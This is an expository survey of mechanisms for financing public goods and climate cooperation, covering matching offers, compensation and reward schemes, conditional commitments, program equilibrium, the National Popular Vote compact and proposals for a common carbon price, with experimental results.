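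In a later version of the model, Guttman (1982, *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*) found that people choose a matching rate of 1 if being richer wouldn't make them want more of the shared good. If it would, they generally choose lower rates in larger groups. In one calculation, 100 contributors who each spend 1% of their income on the good settle on a rate of about 0.33. He also pointed out that matching takes a lot of information about the other contributors, which costs more to collect in a large group and is worth less to each member.

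Laboratory results gave the idea some support. Guttman reported in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence* that one person's contributions tended to rise with another's, whereas the conventional theory predicts that people give less when others give more. Combined contributions fell at first and later recovered. Conditional cooperators would produce a similar pattern without calculating any matching rates, so these results don't show that people were matching for the strategic reasons in the model.

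### Matching cuts in emissions

*The Efficiency of Voluntary Pollution Abatement when Countries can Commit* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2009) applies the two-stage game to pollution. Each country announces how much it will cut for every tonne the other cuts directly. Its total obligation is its own direct cut plus the matching cuts it owes.

With two countries, the equilibrium matching rates multiply to 1. For example, one country might match at a rate of 2 and the other at 0.5. When the first country cuts a tonne directly, the second adds half a tonne. When the second cuts a tonne directly, the first adds two. Either way, the first country makes two-thirds of the total cut and the second makes one-third, so the first has no reason to prefer cutting directly over matching, or to raise its rate. In this model, the shares reflect how much each country gains from lower pollution compared with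 what it loses by cutting.

The countries can then trade their remaining emission allowances, so that the cuts happen where they cost least. Boadway and colleagues show that the outcome is efficient even if the countries' technologies differ, and that the result extends to any number of countries. But they assume that countries can bind themselves to their rates, and write that "what determines the commitment ability of countries remains an open question".

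Once A has paid 1 in the four-country example, B owes 0.6 and would get only 0.24 of that back, so B saves 0.36 by breaking its promise. Guttman's answer was that the parties meet again, and nobody will believe a country's next offer if it didn't honour the last one. That works for neighbours who deal with each other every year, but less well for a large, one-off cut by a government that may be out of office when the match falls due. Boadway and colleagues mention that countries could also pay deposits to a neutral institution and get them back if they keep their promises.

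### What happens if only one country can commit

Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, found that whether one reliable matcher is better than none depends on which country's outcome is considered. Their model has two countries, Rome and Greece, that divide their money between private spending and a shared good. The table shows a simple case worked out from their formulas. Each country has 100 to spend, and its score is the amount of the shared good multiplied by the money it has left.

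| | Rome pays | Greece pays | Shared good | Rome's score | Greece's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matches | 33 | 33 | 67 | 4,444 | 4,444 |
| Both match at a rate of 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Only Rome matches, at a rate of 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 5,625 | 3,750 |
| Rome pays a fixed sum only if Greece pays a set amount | 25 | 75 | 100 | 7,500 | 2,500 |

When only Rome can commit, it announces a matching rate of 0.5 and stops giving directly. Rome then pays less than it would without matching, while Greece pays 50% more. The shared good grows a little, but Greece is worse off than it would be without the offer. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) describes the same paradox, in which one-sided matching helps the donor and harms the recipient, and shows that adding a commitment device can avoid it.

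The last row replaces the matching rate with a single all-or-nothing offer. Fundraisers call this a challenge gift, and *Essays on Public Good Contribution* models the corporate version this way. The total is efficient, but Rome takes more than the whole gain because Greece's only alternative is to pay for everything itself. This result requires Rome to be able to commit to paying nothing if Greece falls short. If Greece doesn't believe that commitment and expects both countries to return to ordinary giving, Rome has to leave Greece with a score of at least 4,444. Greece then pays about 56 and Rome 44, and Rome scores slightly less than it would by matching.

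Most international offers look more like Rome's than like the one in the second row. A rich country that can commit may sincerely describe its match as generous when the match mostly shifts the burden to its partner.

### Unknown benefits and offsetting cuts

Matching rates also have to fit what each country gains. Suppose again that D gets only 0.2 from each unit. If the others matched at 0.6, D would get back 0.56 for every 1 it paid, so it would refuse. The other three would each have to match at more than 1.33 for D to gain by contributing. Every country therefore has a reason to understate its gains, since a country that seems reluctant attracts a better rate.

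Liu (2014) thinks the information problem is much worse between countries, because it is difficult or impossible to know the combined preferences of a whole population. He also finds that reaching the efficient outcome takes higher matching rates, and so more ambitious promises, than reaching one that only leaves everyone better off. For both reasons, he thinks gradual improvement is better than aiming for the efficient outcome at once.

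Even if matchers are honest and the rates are right, a country can pay for its matches by cutting something else. Rome does this openly when it gives up its direct contribution. A government could do it less visibly by using its vaccine budget to match its neighbours' climate spending.

Boadway and colleagues examined this possibility by adding a second shared good, which the two countries fund after the first. As long as both contribute to the second good, they adjust their later payments in ways that cancel the match's effect on each of them. Rome then has no reason to offer a match. The same assumption makes matching unnecessary in their model of pollution. If both countries will later contribute to another shared good, they end up sharing any loss to either one, so each makes efficient emission cuts in its own interest.

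No finance ministry adjusts its spending that exactly, but partial offsetting is quite plausible, and a scheme that counts only the matched payments would fail to detect it.

### Paying the other side to cooperate

The economist Hal Varian proposed a more general solution, the compensation mechanism, in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (1994). It applies when the parties know each other's costs and benefits but their regulator doesn't.

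For example, a factory's smoke might cost a laundry $30 per tonne. Each firm names a price per tonne. The factory pays a tax at the price the laundry named, and the laundry receives compensation at the price the factory named. The factory also pays a small fine if the two prices differ.

To avoid the fine, the factory names the price it expects the laundry to name. If the factory names $40, the laundry receives $10 more per tonne of smoke than the smoke costs it. The laundry then wants more smoke, so it names a lower price to reduce the factory's tax. If the factory names $20, the laundry wants less smoke and names a higher price. $30 is the only price at which neither firm wants to change its answer, and it makes the factory take account of the full harm it causes.

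A simpler version works for the prisoner's dilemma and doesn't need a regulator to set the terms. Each player offers to pay the other for cooperating before both decide whether to cooperate. Suppose A and B are the only two countries, and each contribution of 1 returns 0.6 to each of them. A loses 0.4 by contributing, so B can persuade A to contribute by offering 0.4, and B still gains 0.2. A makes the same offer to B, the two transfers cancel out, and each country gains 0.2.

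James Andreoni and Hal Varian tested this in a laboratory in 1999. Cooperation rose from about a quarter of decisions in the ordinary game to about half once players could make binding offers to pay each other for cooperating, although the theory predicted that everyone would cooperate. Gary Charness, Guillaume Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin ran a similar test in 2007 with several versions of the game. Cooperation was between 11% and 18% without payments and between 43% and 68% with them, and it was most likely when the two players had offered the same amount.

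The problem is easier with pairs of players, as in those cases. In the four-country example, A needs 0.6 to make up for its loss, but its contribution is worth only 0.4 to each of the others. B, C and D would therefore have to share the payment to A, as donors do with climate finance, which makes paying for cooperation another public goods game.

### Rewards for giving more than average

Josef Falkinger suggested comparing each contribution with the average of everyone else's. People who give more than that average receive a reward for each extra unit, and people who give less pay a charge at the same rate. Total charges always equal total rewards, so the scheme needs no outside money.

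Falkinger's formula gives a rate of 0.75 for four countries. If all four pay, nobody receives or owes anything, and each gains 0.6 as usual. If D stays out, it falls short of the others' average by 1 and owes 0.75. That leaves it with 0.45 instead of 1.2, less than the 0.6 it gets by paying. A, B and C receive 0.25 each and also end up with 0.45.

In experiments that Falkinger published with Ernst Fehr, Simon Gächter and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer in 2000, this rule raised contributions immediately and by a large amount. Behaviour also came close to what the theory predicted for self-interested players, which is rare in public goods games.

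The rule has an advantage over matching because whoever runs it needs to know only the size of the group, not what each member gains. Members also don't have to guess what rates the others will announce. But someone has to collect 0.75 from D. A national government could collect such a payment from firms or towns, whereas a group of countries would need D to agree in advance, and probably to pay a deposit.

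### Money left over from a fixed-cost project

When a project needs a fixed sum, organisers may collect more than they need. How they handle the surplus affects how much people risk by giving generously, and is a separate decision from whether to refund contributions when the total falls short.

Suppose the owners of a building need $100,000 for a roof and pledge $120,000. The organiser could keep the extra $20,000. He could return it in proportion to what each owner gave, so that everybody gets back a sixth of their contribution. Or he could spend it on better insulation.

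An owner who expects the others to give $80,000 would like to give exactly $20,000 under any of these rules. The rules differ in what happens if she guesses wrong. If she gives $25,000 to be safe and the organiser keeps the surplus, she has wasted $5,000. With a proportional rebate she gets back only about $1,200 of it, because most of the rebate goes to her neighbours.

Melanie Marks and Rachel Croson compared these three rules in 1998. Groups gave most when the surplus bought more of the shared good. Returning the surplus in proportion to each person's contribution did not significantly raise average contributions compared with keeping it.

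In 2009 Michael Spencer, Stephen Swallow, Jason Shogren and John List tested six kinds of rebate, including lotteries in which one person wins the whole surplus or gets an entire contribution back. Total contributions about equalled the project's value to the group under three of the rules and exceeded it under the other three. Only the proportional rebate, which returns the surplus in proportion to contributions, also led individuals to give about what the project was worth to them. An organiser who wants to raise the most money might therefore choose a lottery, while one who wants to find out whether the project is worth building would do better with the proportional rebate.

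A proportional rebate is close to the opposite of a match, in which I pay more when you give more. With a rebate, anything extra you give once the project is funded reduces what I pay.

### Matches and rebates for charity donors

In fundraising, a rebate usually gives the donor back a share of every gift, as a tax deduction does. For every match there is a rebate that costs the donor the same. If you want a charity to receive $100, you can give $50 and have it doubled, or give $100 and get half of it back.

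Donors don't treat matches and rebates of the same value as equivalent. In a 2003 laboratory study by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman, charities received between 1.2 and 2 times as much under matches. Many people seem to choose how much to give with limited attention to the subsidy. If they ignored it completely, a one-to-one match would bring the charity twice as much as a 50% rebate.

That would also explain the best-known field result. Dean Karlan and John List (2007) wrote to 50,083 previous donors to an American non-profit organisation. A third received an ordinary appeal, and the rest learned that another donor would add $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar they gave. The offer of a match raised the share who gave by 22%, from about 1.8% to 2.2%, and the money received per letter by 19%, not counting the match. But the higher rates had no larger effect than the $1 match. Moving from $1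 to $3 halves the price of getting a dollar to the charity, from 50 cents to 25, so if price were the main reason for the effect, donations should have kept rising. The match may instead have worked as an endorsement, or as a reason to give now.

In a 2011 study of an appeal by the Bavarian State Opera, Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul separated the effect of announcing a large donation from the effect of matching gifts. Among recipients who gave, the average gift was €74 after an ordinary letter and €132 after a letter announcing that a donor had already committed €60,000. When the letter said that this money would be used to match gifts, the average was €101 with a match of €0.50 per euro and €92 with a match of €1 per euro. The opera would have done better to announce the large donation without conditions than to use it for matching.

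All-or-nothing offers may use a donor's money better than matching at a set rate. *Matching Contributions and the Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* found that laboratory groups gave more when an outside source offered a fixed sum only if they reached a target than when it matched their contributions one to one. This fits the earlier theory, since each member's contribution may decide whether the group gets the fixed sum.

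Johanna Epperson and Christiane Reif reviewed the wider evidence on matching in 2019 and found mixed results on whether matches raise what donors pay out of their own pockets. Even if they don't, a charity can still receive more in total, but the increase comes entirely from the matching donor.

Extra giving under a match might also come from other charities or from later years. Jonathan Meer's 2017 study of DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for classroom supplies, found that matches increased giving to eligible requests without reducing giving to similar requests. Stephan Meier's 2007 study of University of Zurich students found that a match raised contributions while it lasted, but fewer of these students gave afterwards, and the long-run effect was negative. Neither study tracked all of people's giving, so some displacement could have gone unnoticed.

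An older doubt is whether the matching donor's gift depends on what others give, which small donors can rarely check. If a foundation would have given its $50,000 anyway, a small donor's gift triggers no extra money, even if the charity promises a match in its leaflet.

### Why governments seldom match one another

Charities can tolerate these weaknesses because a match requires little of the people involved. One donor promises to match gifts, usually up to a fixed limit and for a few weeks. The charity can hold the money in advance, and it counts every gift in the same currency. Nobody has to work out what the cause is worth to anyone else, and if the match rate is wrong, the worst result is that the appeal raises less than hoped.

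Most of this is missing between governments. If the EU offered to match India's emission cuts, they would first have to agree on how much each would have emitted without the deal, which is as open to dispute as the forecasts behind earlier climate pledges. Nobody holds a deposit, and a new parliament could refuse to honour the match after India had closed its power stations.

Matching is easier when governments pay money into a common fund. A 2003 US law limits US contributions to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria to 33% of the total, so every $2 from other donors allows about $1 from the United States. In 2004 the US government held back part of its contribution because other donors hadn't given enough. The Fund's accounts show who has paid what, so nobody needs to judge whether donors are making comparable efforts. But the law sets only a ceiling, so Congress can give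 less however much other donors pay.

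## What happens when each side's promise depends on the other's

Under the US law on the Global Fund, the American contribution depends on what other donors give. If those donors also made their gifts depend on the American contribution, nobody could tell from the promises alone how much anyone would pay.

Suppose two countries each promise to pay if the other pays. They both keep their promises if both pay, but also if neither pays, because then neither condition is met. Together, the promises rule out only the case where one country pays alone.

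One country also usually has to go first. Since neither promise requires anyone to start, both countries can wait indefinitely.

Vague wording makes it even easier for each side to wait. Suppose countries A and B each promise to act once the other has "taken serious steps". B passes a law, and A objects that the law has no budget. B replies that it will fund the law once A has passed one too. Years later, both may still be waiting, though neither has clearly broken its promise.

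### Choosing the largest outcome that fits every offer

The countries can avoid this by agreeing on a rule before they make their offers. They all submit their offers to one collector, who finds the largest group of countries whose conditions can all be met together. Everyone in that group has to pay at the same time.

Suppose country A will pay if at least one other country pays, B if at least two others do, and C and D each if all three others do. The collector starts with all four in the group, removes any country whose condition fails, and rechecks the rest until no more are removed. Each country starts with three others in the group, so every condition holds and all four pay.

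Now suppose D withdraws its offer:

| Step | Still in the group | Others alongside each | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 2 | C, which needs 3 |
| 2 | A, B | 1 | B, which needs 2 |
| 3 | A | 0 | A, which needs 1 |

One withdrawal has reduced the number of payments from four to zero. If C had required only two others to pay, the process would have stopped at the first step, and A, B and C would still have paid.

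This procedure always finds the largest workable group. Suppose the conditions of some group would all hold if its members paid together. The collector would never remove any of them, because when it considered removing the first, all the others would still be in and that member's condition would hold.

The same four offers can produce four payments or none, depending on where the collector starts. If the collector began with no countries and added only those whose conditions were already met, A would be waiting for another country to pay first, and no one would ever join.

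Offers must also never shrink as others do more. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) imposes this restriction in a version where countries can contribute any amount. Suppose A will pay only if B pays, B will pay only if A doesn't, and each must pay when its condition holds. No outcome fits both offers, because if A pays, B won't, so A shouldn't have paid, and if A doesn't pay, B must, so A should have paid too.

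In the four-country example, D gets 0.6 under the original offers if it takes part and nothing if it withdraws. If C requires only two others to take part, D can withdraw and get 1.2 while the others contribute. C's weaker condition protects the group from collapse, but it also lets D free ride. A participation threshold has the same trade-off, but sets the same required number for everyone.

A's offer to pay alongside just one other country is a mistake if A cares only about its own return, because two countries paying alone would each lose 0.2.

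### The conditional contribution mechanism

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a repeated game built on conditional promises. Each person names a number k and promises to contribute if at least k people, including themselves, contribute.

A single round can still end with nobody contributing. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) analyzes a five-player game in which each contributor gives up 10 points and every player receives 6 points per contribution. Any number of contributors except one can be an equilibrium, including zero, for the same reason as under a participation threshold.

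The main theoretical result concerns repeated play by cautious people. They change an offer only if the change wouldn't leave them worse off given everyone else's last offers. They also make only new offers that Reischmann and Oechssler call "unexploitable", ones that couldn't make them contribute in an outcome worse for them than the present one. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people follow both rules, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

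For example, suppose three of the five players contribute, each on the condition that two others do, and the other two refuse. The refusers earn 28 points a round and the contributors 18. If all five contributed, each would earn 30. Either refuser can safely offer to contribute if all four others do, because the offer has no effect until the other refuser also agrees. Once both refusers make this offer, all five contribute.

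The proof rules out inefficient outcomes, but an efficient outcome can still include a free rider. When four people contribute and one refuses, the refuser earns 34 and has no reason to accept the 30 they would earn by contributing too.

Reischmann tested the mechanism with 195 people in Heidelberg, who played for 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Some groups used it, while others simply chose whether to contribute. In one setting, everyone benefited equally from the project and knew it. In the other, each person had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from the project and didn't know who else benefited. These are the contribution rates in the second half of the experiment, counting only people who benefited:

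| | Conditional offers | Plain voluntary giving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, known benefits | 93% | 60% |
| Unequal, private benefits | 81% | 53% |

Both differences were statistically significant, although the first compares only eight groups with seven. Contributions started at similar levels, then fell under voluntary giving but not under the mechanism. With equal benefits, at least four people contributed in each of the last four rounds. With private benefits, cooperation collapsed in some groups near the end after members tried to free ride.

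The participants were less cautious than the theory assumes. Only 41% of offers with equal benefits and 53% of those with private benefits followed both rules. Even so, all 14 groups that settled on a stable outcome reached an efficient one, so the theory predicted final outcomes better than the offers that led to them.

*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extended the idea to contributions of different sizes. Each person makes two offers of the form "I will give x if the total reaches y". Suppose each of the four countries is paying 0.5, for a total of 2, and A would like everyone to pay 1. If A could make only one offer and promised 1 if the total reached 4, its condition would fail, A would pay nothing, and the total would drop below what the others required. With two offers, A can keep the current deal available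 while proposing the better one. If the other three add the same proposal, all four can move to paying 1.

When each side's promise depends on the other's, outcomes provably become efficient eventually if people follow the same cautious rules. In an experiment, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when participants knew one another's benefits, and contributions were higher than under voluntary giving.

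*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, a preliminary draft by Oechssler (2026), describes a mechanism that lets countries combine different promises, such as cutting emissions, paying for adaptation and banning deforestation. After each round, the mechanism resets everyone's offers to match the outcome it has just chosen. The proof assumes that players expect others to stick to these reset offers. That assumption is plausible in a laboratory where players have no other information, but less so for governments that follow one another's elections.

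Oechssler also helped organise a fundraiser for Ukraine that used a similar rule. Someone who offered €50, for example, would have to give it only if at least 50 people promised €50 or more. The appeal raised over €60,000. He gives no figure for a comparable appeal without the rule, so it is unclear how much of the money the rule brought in.

### Promises that refer directly to each other

Two parties might also manage without a collector if each promise took account of the other's terms. This seems to create an endless regress, because each party has to know what the other will do before it can work out what to do itself.

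In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that what he called program equilibrium avoids this regress. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma, A and B, each submit a program that can read the other's code before choosing a move. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) describes both players submitting a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. Each program only compares the two texts, so it doesn't need to predict what the other will do. If B alters its program to exploit A, the texts no longer match, so A's program defects as well and B gains nothing.

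The drawback is that a harmless difference, such as an extra space, also prevents cooperation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided this with programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Each proof seems to depend on the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem removes the circularity. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate", which would be true if it had a proof because each program cooperates when it finds one.

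Oesterheld's own solution is simpler. His program usually simulates the other program and copies its move, but with a small probability it cooperates without simulating anything. If two such programs meet and that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so both original programs cooperate.

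These more flexible programs also have limits. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that programs relying on simulation can't achieve that whole range unless they share a source of random numbers.

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar "commitment folk theorem" in 2010 for two-player games. Each player chooses a commitment device from a fixed list, and each device specifies what to do against every device the other player might choose. Gürdal and colleagues compare this to telling a lawyer to choose a strategy based on the opposing lawyer's. Again there is no regress, because each device responds to the one the other player has already chosen. With a suitable list, any feasible outcome that gives both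 players at least what they could guarantee themselves can be an equilibrium.

The theorem also covers some quite unfair outcomes. Suppose two countries, A and B, can make payments, and each payment of 1 returns 0.6 to each country. If both pay 1, each gains 0.2. If A pays 1 and B pays only 0.7, A gains 0.02 and B gains 0.32. A still does slightly better than without a deal, so this can be an equilibrium too. The theory shows that mutual promises can work without contradiction, but the parties still have to agree on which outcome they want.

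All these results also assume that the promises are binding and transparent. A player can't override its program after reading the other's, and the code each player shows must be the code that runs. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the theory could describe AI agents or institutions that can read one another's rules. A published law is fairly close to readable code, but a parliament can repeal it.

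### The National Popular Vote compact

The Free State Project, a libertarian movement in the United States, shows how a mutual promise can fail when it isn't binding. Its supporters pledged to move to New Hampshire within five years of 20,000 people signing up. The project reached that number in 2016, but by 2022 it counted only about 6,000 movers. Collecting the pledges in one place assured people that others were interested, but it didn't oblige anyone to move.

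The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a conditional commitment made through state laws. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to become president, and most states give all of theirs to the candidate who wins that state. States that join the compact agree to give theirs to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the member states together hold at least 270.

A state that alone pledged its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote could give them to a candidate its own voters had rejected, without ensuring that the national winner became president. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact removes that risk because each state passes its own law, and the laws take effect together only when the member states have enough electoral votes to decide the election. This condition is easy to check because each state's number of electoral votes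 is public. No neutral body holds deposits or chooses the outcome.

The compact also avoids the weakness of Tennenholtz's copy-matching program, because it counts states that have enacted the agreement in "substantially the same form". A small difference in wording doesn't exclude a state, but courts may have to decide how much the wording can differ.

Virginia joined in April 2026, bringing the compact to 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes (NPR, *Virginia joins a national effort*, 2026). The total was still 222 in late November, after the midterm elections (Worcester, *After Midterm Wins, Democrats Eye Replacing Electoral College With Popular Vote*, 2026). The compact needs another 48 votes by 20 July 2028 to govern that year's election.

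The midterms gave Democrats full control of five more state governments, according to The Center Square's *Midterms Could Prove Fatal to Electoral College*. These are Pennsylvania (19 electoral votes), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). If no other states join, both Pennsylvania and Michigan are needed to reach 270. The other four would bring the total to 268 without Michigan, or 264 without Pennsylvania.

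Twenty years after the campaign began, the main obstacle is political disagreement. Every member state so far has voted Democratic in recent presidential elections, and opponents don't want a national popular vote even if other states bring it about. A conditional promise can reassure supportive states that fear acting alone, but it gives a state that opposes the change no reason to join.

Reaching 270 electoral votes might not settle whether the compact takes effect. Worcester reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department would challenge it, up to the Supreme Court if necessary.

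Members might also regret their promise once it applied. Donald Trump won the popular vote in 2024 but lost in all 18 of the current member states. If the compact had been in force with these members, each would have had to give him its electoral votes. To prevent states from backing out at such a moment, the compact delays any withdrawal made in the last six months of a president's term until the next president has qualified. A legislature could still try to repeal its law during those months, and a court would then have to decide whether the state remained bound.

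## A common commitment measured in one unit

Every state in the National Popular Vote compact promises the same thing, so no legislature has to work out whether another state's promise is worth as much as its own. Climate pledges are much harder to compare. A common commitment would avoid this difficulty, because every participant accepts the same obligation, stated in one unit, if the others do too. Shortly before the Paris conference, MacKay and colleagues argued in *Price carbon — I will if you will* (2015) that the unit should be a price on carbon emissions.

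### From reciprocity to a carbon price

The argument has five premises:

1. People keep cooperating only if others do too.
2. To reciprocate, a government has to be able to compare others' efforts with its own.
3. It can't do this when each country writes its own target.
4. It can if every country accepts the same number.
5. For climate policy, the best number is a carbon price.

The evidence for reciprocity includes the experiments on conditional cooperators and some older field studies. Villagers in the Alps, for example, have shared grazing land for centuries under rules that bind all of them.

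The main evidence about national targets comes from the Kyoto negotiations, where negotiators tried at least ten formulas for sharing out the cuts and agreed on none. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft report in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* that the EU offered a 15% cut under a common rule and accepted only 8% when negotiators could not agree on one. The final targets of industrialised countries ran from an 8% cut to a 10% increase, and those of individual EU members from a 30% cut to a 40% increase.

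MacKay and colleagues compare a common number to a speed limit. If drivers could choose their own limits, each would pick the speed they wanted to drive, and the police would have nothing useful to enforce. But drivers will accept a lower limit if it also slows everyone else down.

### Voting for a level that binds everyone

Suppose each of the four countries can pay any amount from 0 to 1. If A chooses only its own payment, it loses 0.6 of every unit it pays, so it pledges nothing. Now suppose that each country names a level and a referee makes all four pay the lowest level named. At level x, each country pays x and gets back 0.4 × 4x, or 1.6x, for a gain of 0.6x. A's results are:

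| Lowest level the others name | A names 0 | A names 0.5 | A names 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Naming 1 is never worse for A than naming a lower level, because A can't end up paying more than the others, and if A's number is the lowest, raising it raises everyone's payment. MacKay and colleagues describe the same effect with ten players who have $10 each. Every dollar in the common pot returns 20 cents to each player, so a selfish player contributes nothing when pledges are separate but pledges the full $10 when the lowest pledge binds everyone.

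One reluctant country can block the agreement. If D gets only 0.2 from each unit paid, it loses a net 0.2 for every unit of the common level, so it names 0 and nobody pays anything.

MacKay and colleagues therefore suggest a super-majority vote. In one version, which Cramton and colleagues describe, each country names the highest price it would accept. The treaty adopts the highest price acceptable to countries with, say, 70% of emissions, and only the countries that named at least that price join.

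D can no longer block the deal, but countries can free ride again. With four equal countries, a 70% threshold requires three, as in the earlier treaty with a threshold of three, and each country would like to be the one left out. The vote alone isn't enough to prevent this, so Cramton and colleagues suggest that the members could adopt penalties to bring outsiders in.

### What price would a majority choose?

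In 2014, the economist Martin Weitzman examined majority voting on a common carbon price. A country that sets its own price weighs the cost of its cuts against the small benefit it gets from them. When it votes on a common price, it also counts the benefit it gets from other countries' cuts, because a higher price produces those too.

For example, take five countries of equal size. Cutting one tonne anywhere is worth $2 to the first, $4 to the second, and $6, $10 and $18 to the others. Each further tonne costs proportionately more to cut. Acting alone, each country would set a price equal to its own benefit. Voting on a common price, each wants five times as much, because it gets the benefit of five countries' cuts while paying for one country's:

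| Benefit from one tonne | $2 | $4 | $6 | $10 | $18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price it would set alone | $2 | $4 | $6 | $10 | $18 |
| Common price it would vote for | $10 | $20 | $30 | $50 | $90 |

A majority prefers $30 to anything lower, and a different majority prefers it to anything higher. The efficient price is $40, the combined benefit to all five countries of cutting a tonne of emissions. The vote gives a lower price because two countries with unusually large benefits raise the average benefit above the median. If the median and the average were equal, majority voting would give the efficient price.

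A vote on 190 national targets has no such middle, because every country can propose a new list that gives itself an easier target. With a single price, countries can disagree only about whether it should be higher or lower.

However, the first country in the example is worse off at any price above $20 than if nobody cut emissions. It would have to accept majority rule before knowing the result, and then stay in after losing the vote. Weitzman imagined a world climate assembly whose members had already agreed to do both.

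### Collecting the price and sharing the cost

The treaty would set a minimum for each country's average carbon price, which is its revenue from carbon charges divided by its emissions. At an agreed price of $20 a tonne, a country that emits 100 million tonnes a year has to collect at least $2 billion a year. It can tax fuel, sell emission permits or do both, and it keeps the money, which it could use to cut taxes on wages, for instance.

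Poorer countries would need help with the cost. Cramton and colleagues estimate that if India priced its two billion tonnes of emissions at $20 a tonne and cut them by 10%, the net cost would be about $2 billion. Each tonne cut would cost $10 on average, and the revenue from the remaining tonnes would stay in India.

Each country's transfer depends on how far its emissions per person are above or below the world average. Suppose that average is 5 tonnes and the treaty sets a transfer of $1 a tonne. A country of 100 million people who emit 15 tonnes each is a billion tonnes over the average and pays $1 billion. A country of the same size that emits 2 tonnes a person is 300 million tonnes under and receives $300 million. The excesses and shortfalls add up to zero across the world, so the fund balances.

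If the transfer rate is too high, rich countries will vote for a low carbon price to limit what they owe, and if it is too low, poor countries will do the same to limit their costs. Cramton and colleagues would set the rate at the median of the proposals from the countries with the least money at stake.

MacKay and colleagues also suggest making transfers proportional to the agreed price. In the four-country example, the 0.1 that A, B and C could each pay to persuade D would then rise with the common level, so D would vote for the full level. This works only if D believes it will be paid, and donors' record on climate finance gives it some reason to doubt that.

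### An experiment with three kinds of negotiation

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested the idea on 500 people in Munich. Participants played in groups of four, with new partners in each of five rounds. In the main sessions, group members had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the shared project. Each member first decided whether to join a three-minute negotiation, and then all four decided how much to contribute.

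Some groups negotiated separate commitments, with each participant binding only themselves. In others, everyone who joined had to agree on a list of contributions, which could differ from person to person. The remaining groups negotiated a uniform minimum contribution. Each participant proposed a number, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone who had joined.

In some sessions the computer enforced these commitments, and in others players could ignore them. The table gives the results as percentages of the efficient level, averaged over all players, including those who stayed out of the negotiation:

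| | Separate | Tailored | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, with enforcement | 45 | 48 | 83 |
| Amount promised, without enforcement | 65 | 25 | 78 |
| Contributions, without enforcement | 34 | 34 | 52 |
| Contributions by identical players, with enforcement | 41 | 58 | 57 |

The uniform minimum produced much higher contributions, although about a fifth of players stayed out of those negotiations, roughly as many as with separate commitments. Enforcement also helped it most. Even without enforcement, groups negotiating a uniform minimum contributed more than groups using either of the other methods with enforcement. They delivered 52% after promising 78%, but standard theory predicts that selfish players would deliver nothing.

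Only 43% of tailored negotiations produced a deal, but those deals averaged 87% of the efficient level. Part of the difference between the uniform and tailored results comes from whether participants could block an agreement. The uniform rule automatically put the lowest proposal into effect, so nobody could block it, whereas any participant could block a deal under the tailored rule. The experiment therefore varied both whether participants had a veto and whether they negotiated over one number or several.

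The sessions with identical players were meant to isolate the advantage of having an obvious number to agree on. When everyone is the same, equal contributions are an obvious tailored deal, and the gap between tailored negotiations and the uniform minimum disappeared. Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that tailored negotiations did worse in the main sessions mainly because they lacked an obvious deal. But with identical players, tailored negotiations did only 10 percentage points better, while the uniform minimum did 26 points worse. Most of the change in the gap therefore came from the uniform minimum doing worse, which their explanation doesn't account for. Lower participation may be part of the reason.

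Earlier experiments mostly found that minimum contributions raise cooperation, but results were mixed on whether people join voluntarily. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that a rule based on the lowest proposal would fail among 192 countries, since some would always propose almost nothing. They suggest starting with a few large economies and bringing in others through border charges and financial help.

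### Price or quantity

Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole of the Toulouse School of Economics proposed a cap on world emissions, with permits that countries could trade. Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017) explain in *Global Carbon Pricing* that Gollier and Tirole preferred a cap for monitoring reasons, while the book's other contributors favoured a minimum price.

A government can undermine a carbon price without appearing to. Suppose it charges power stations $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, but also pays coal mines a $20 subsidy for every tonne their coal will release. If the mines pass the subsidy on, burning coal costs the same as before, while the official accounts show a carbon price of $20.

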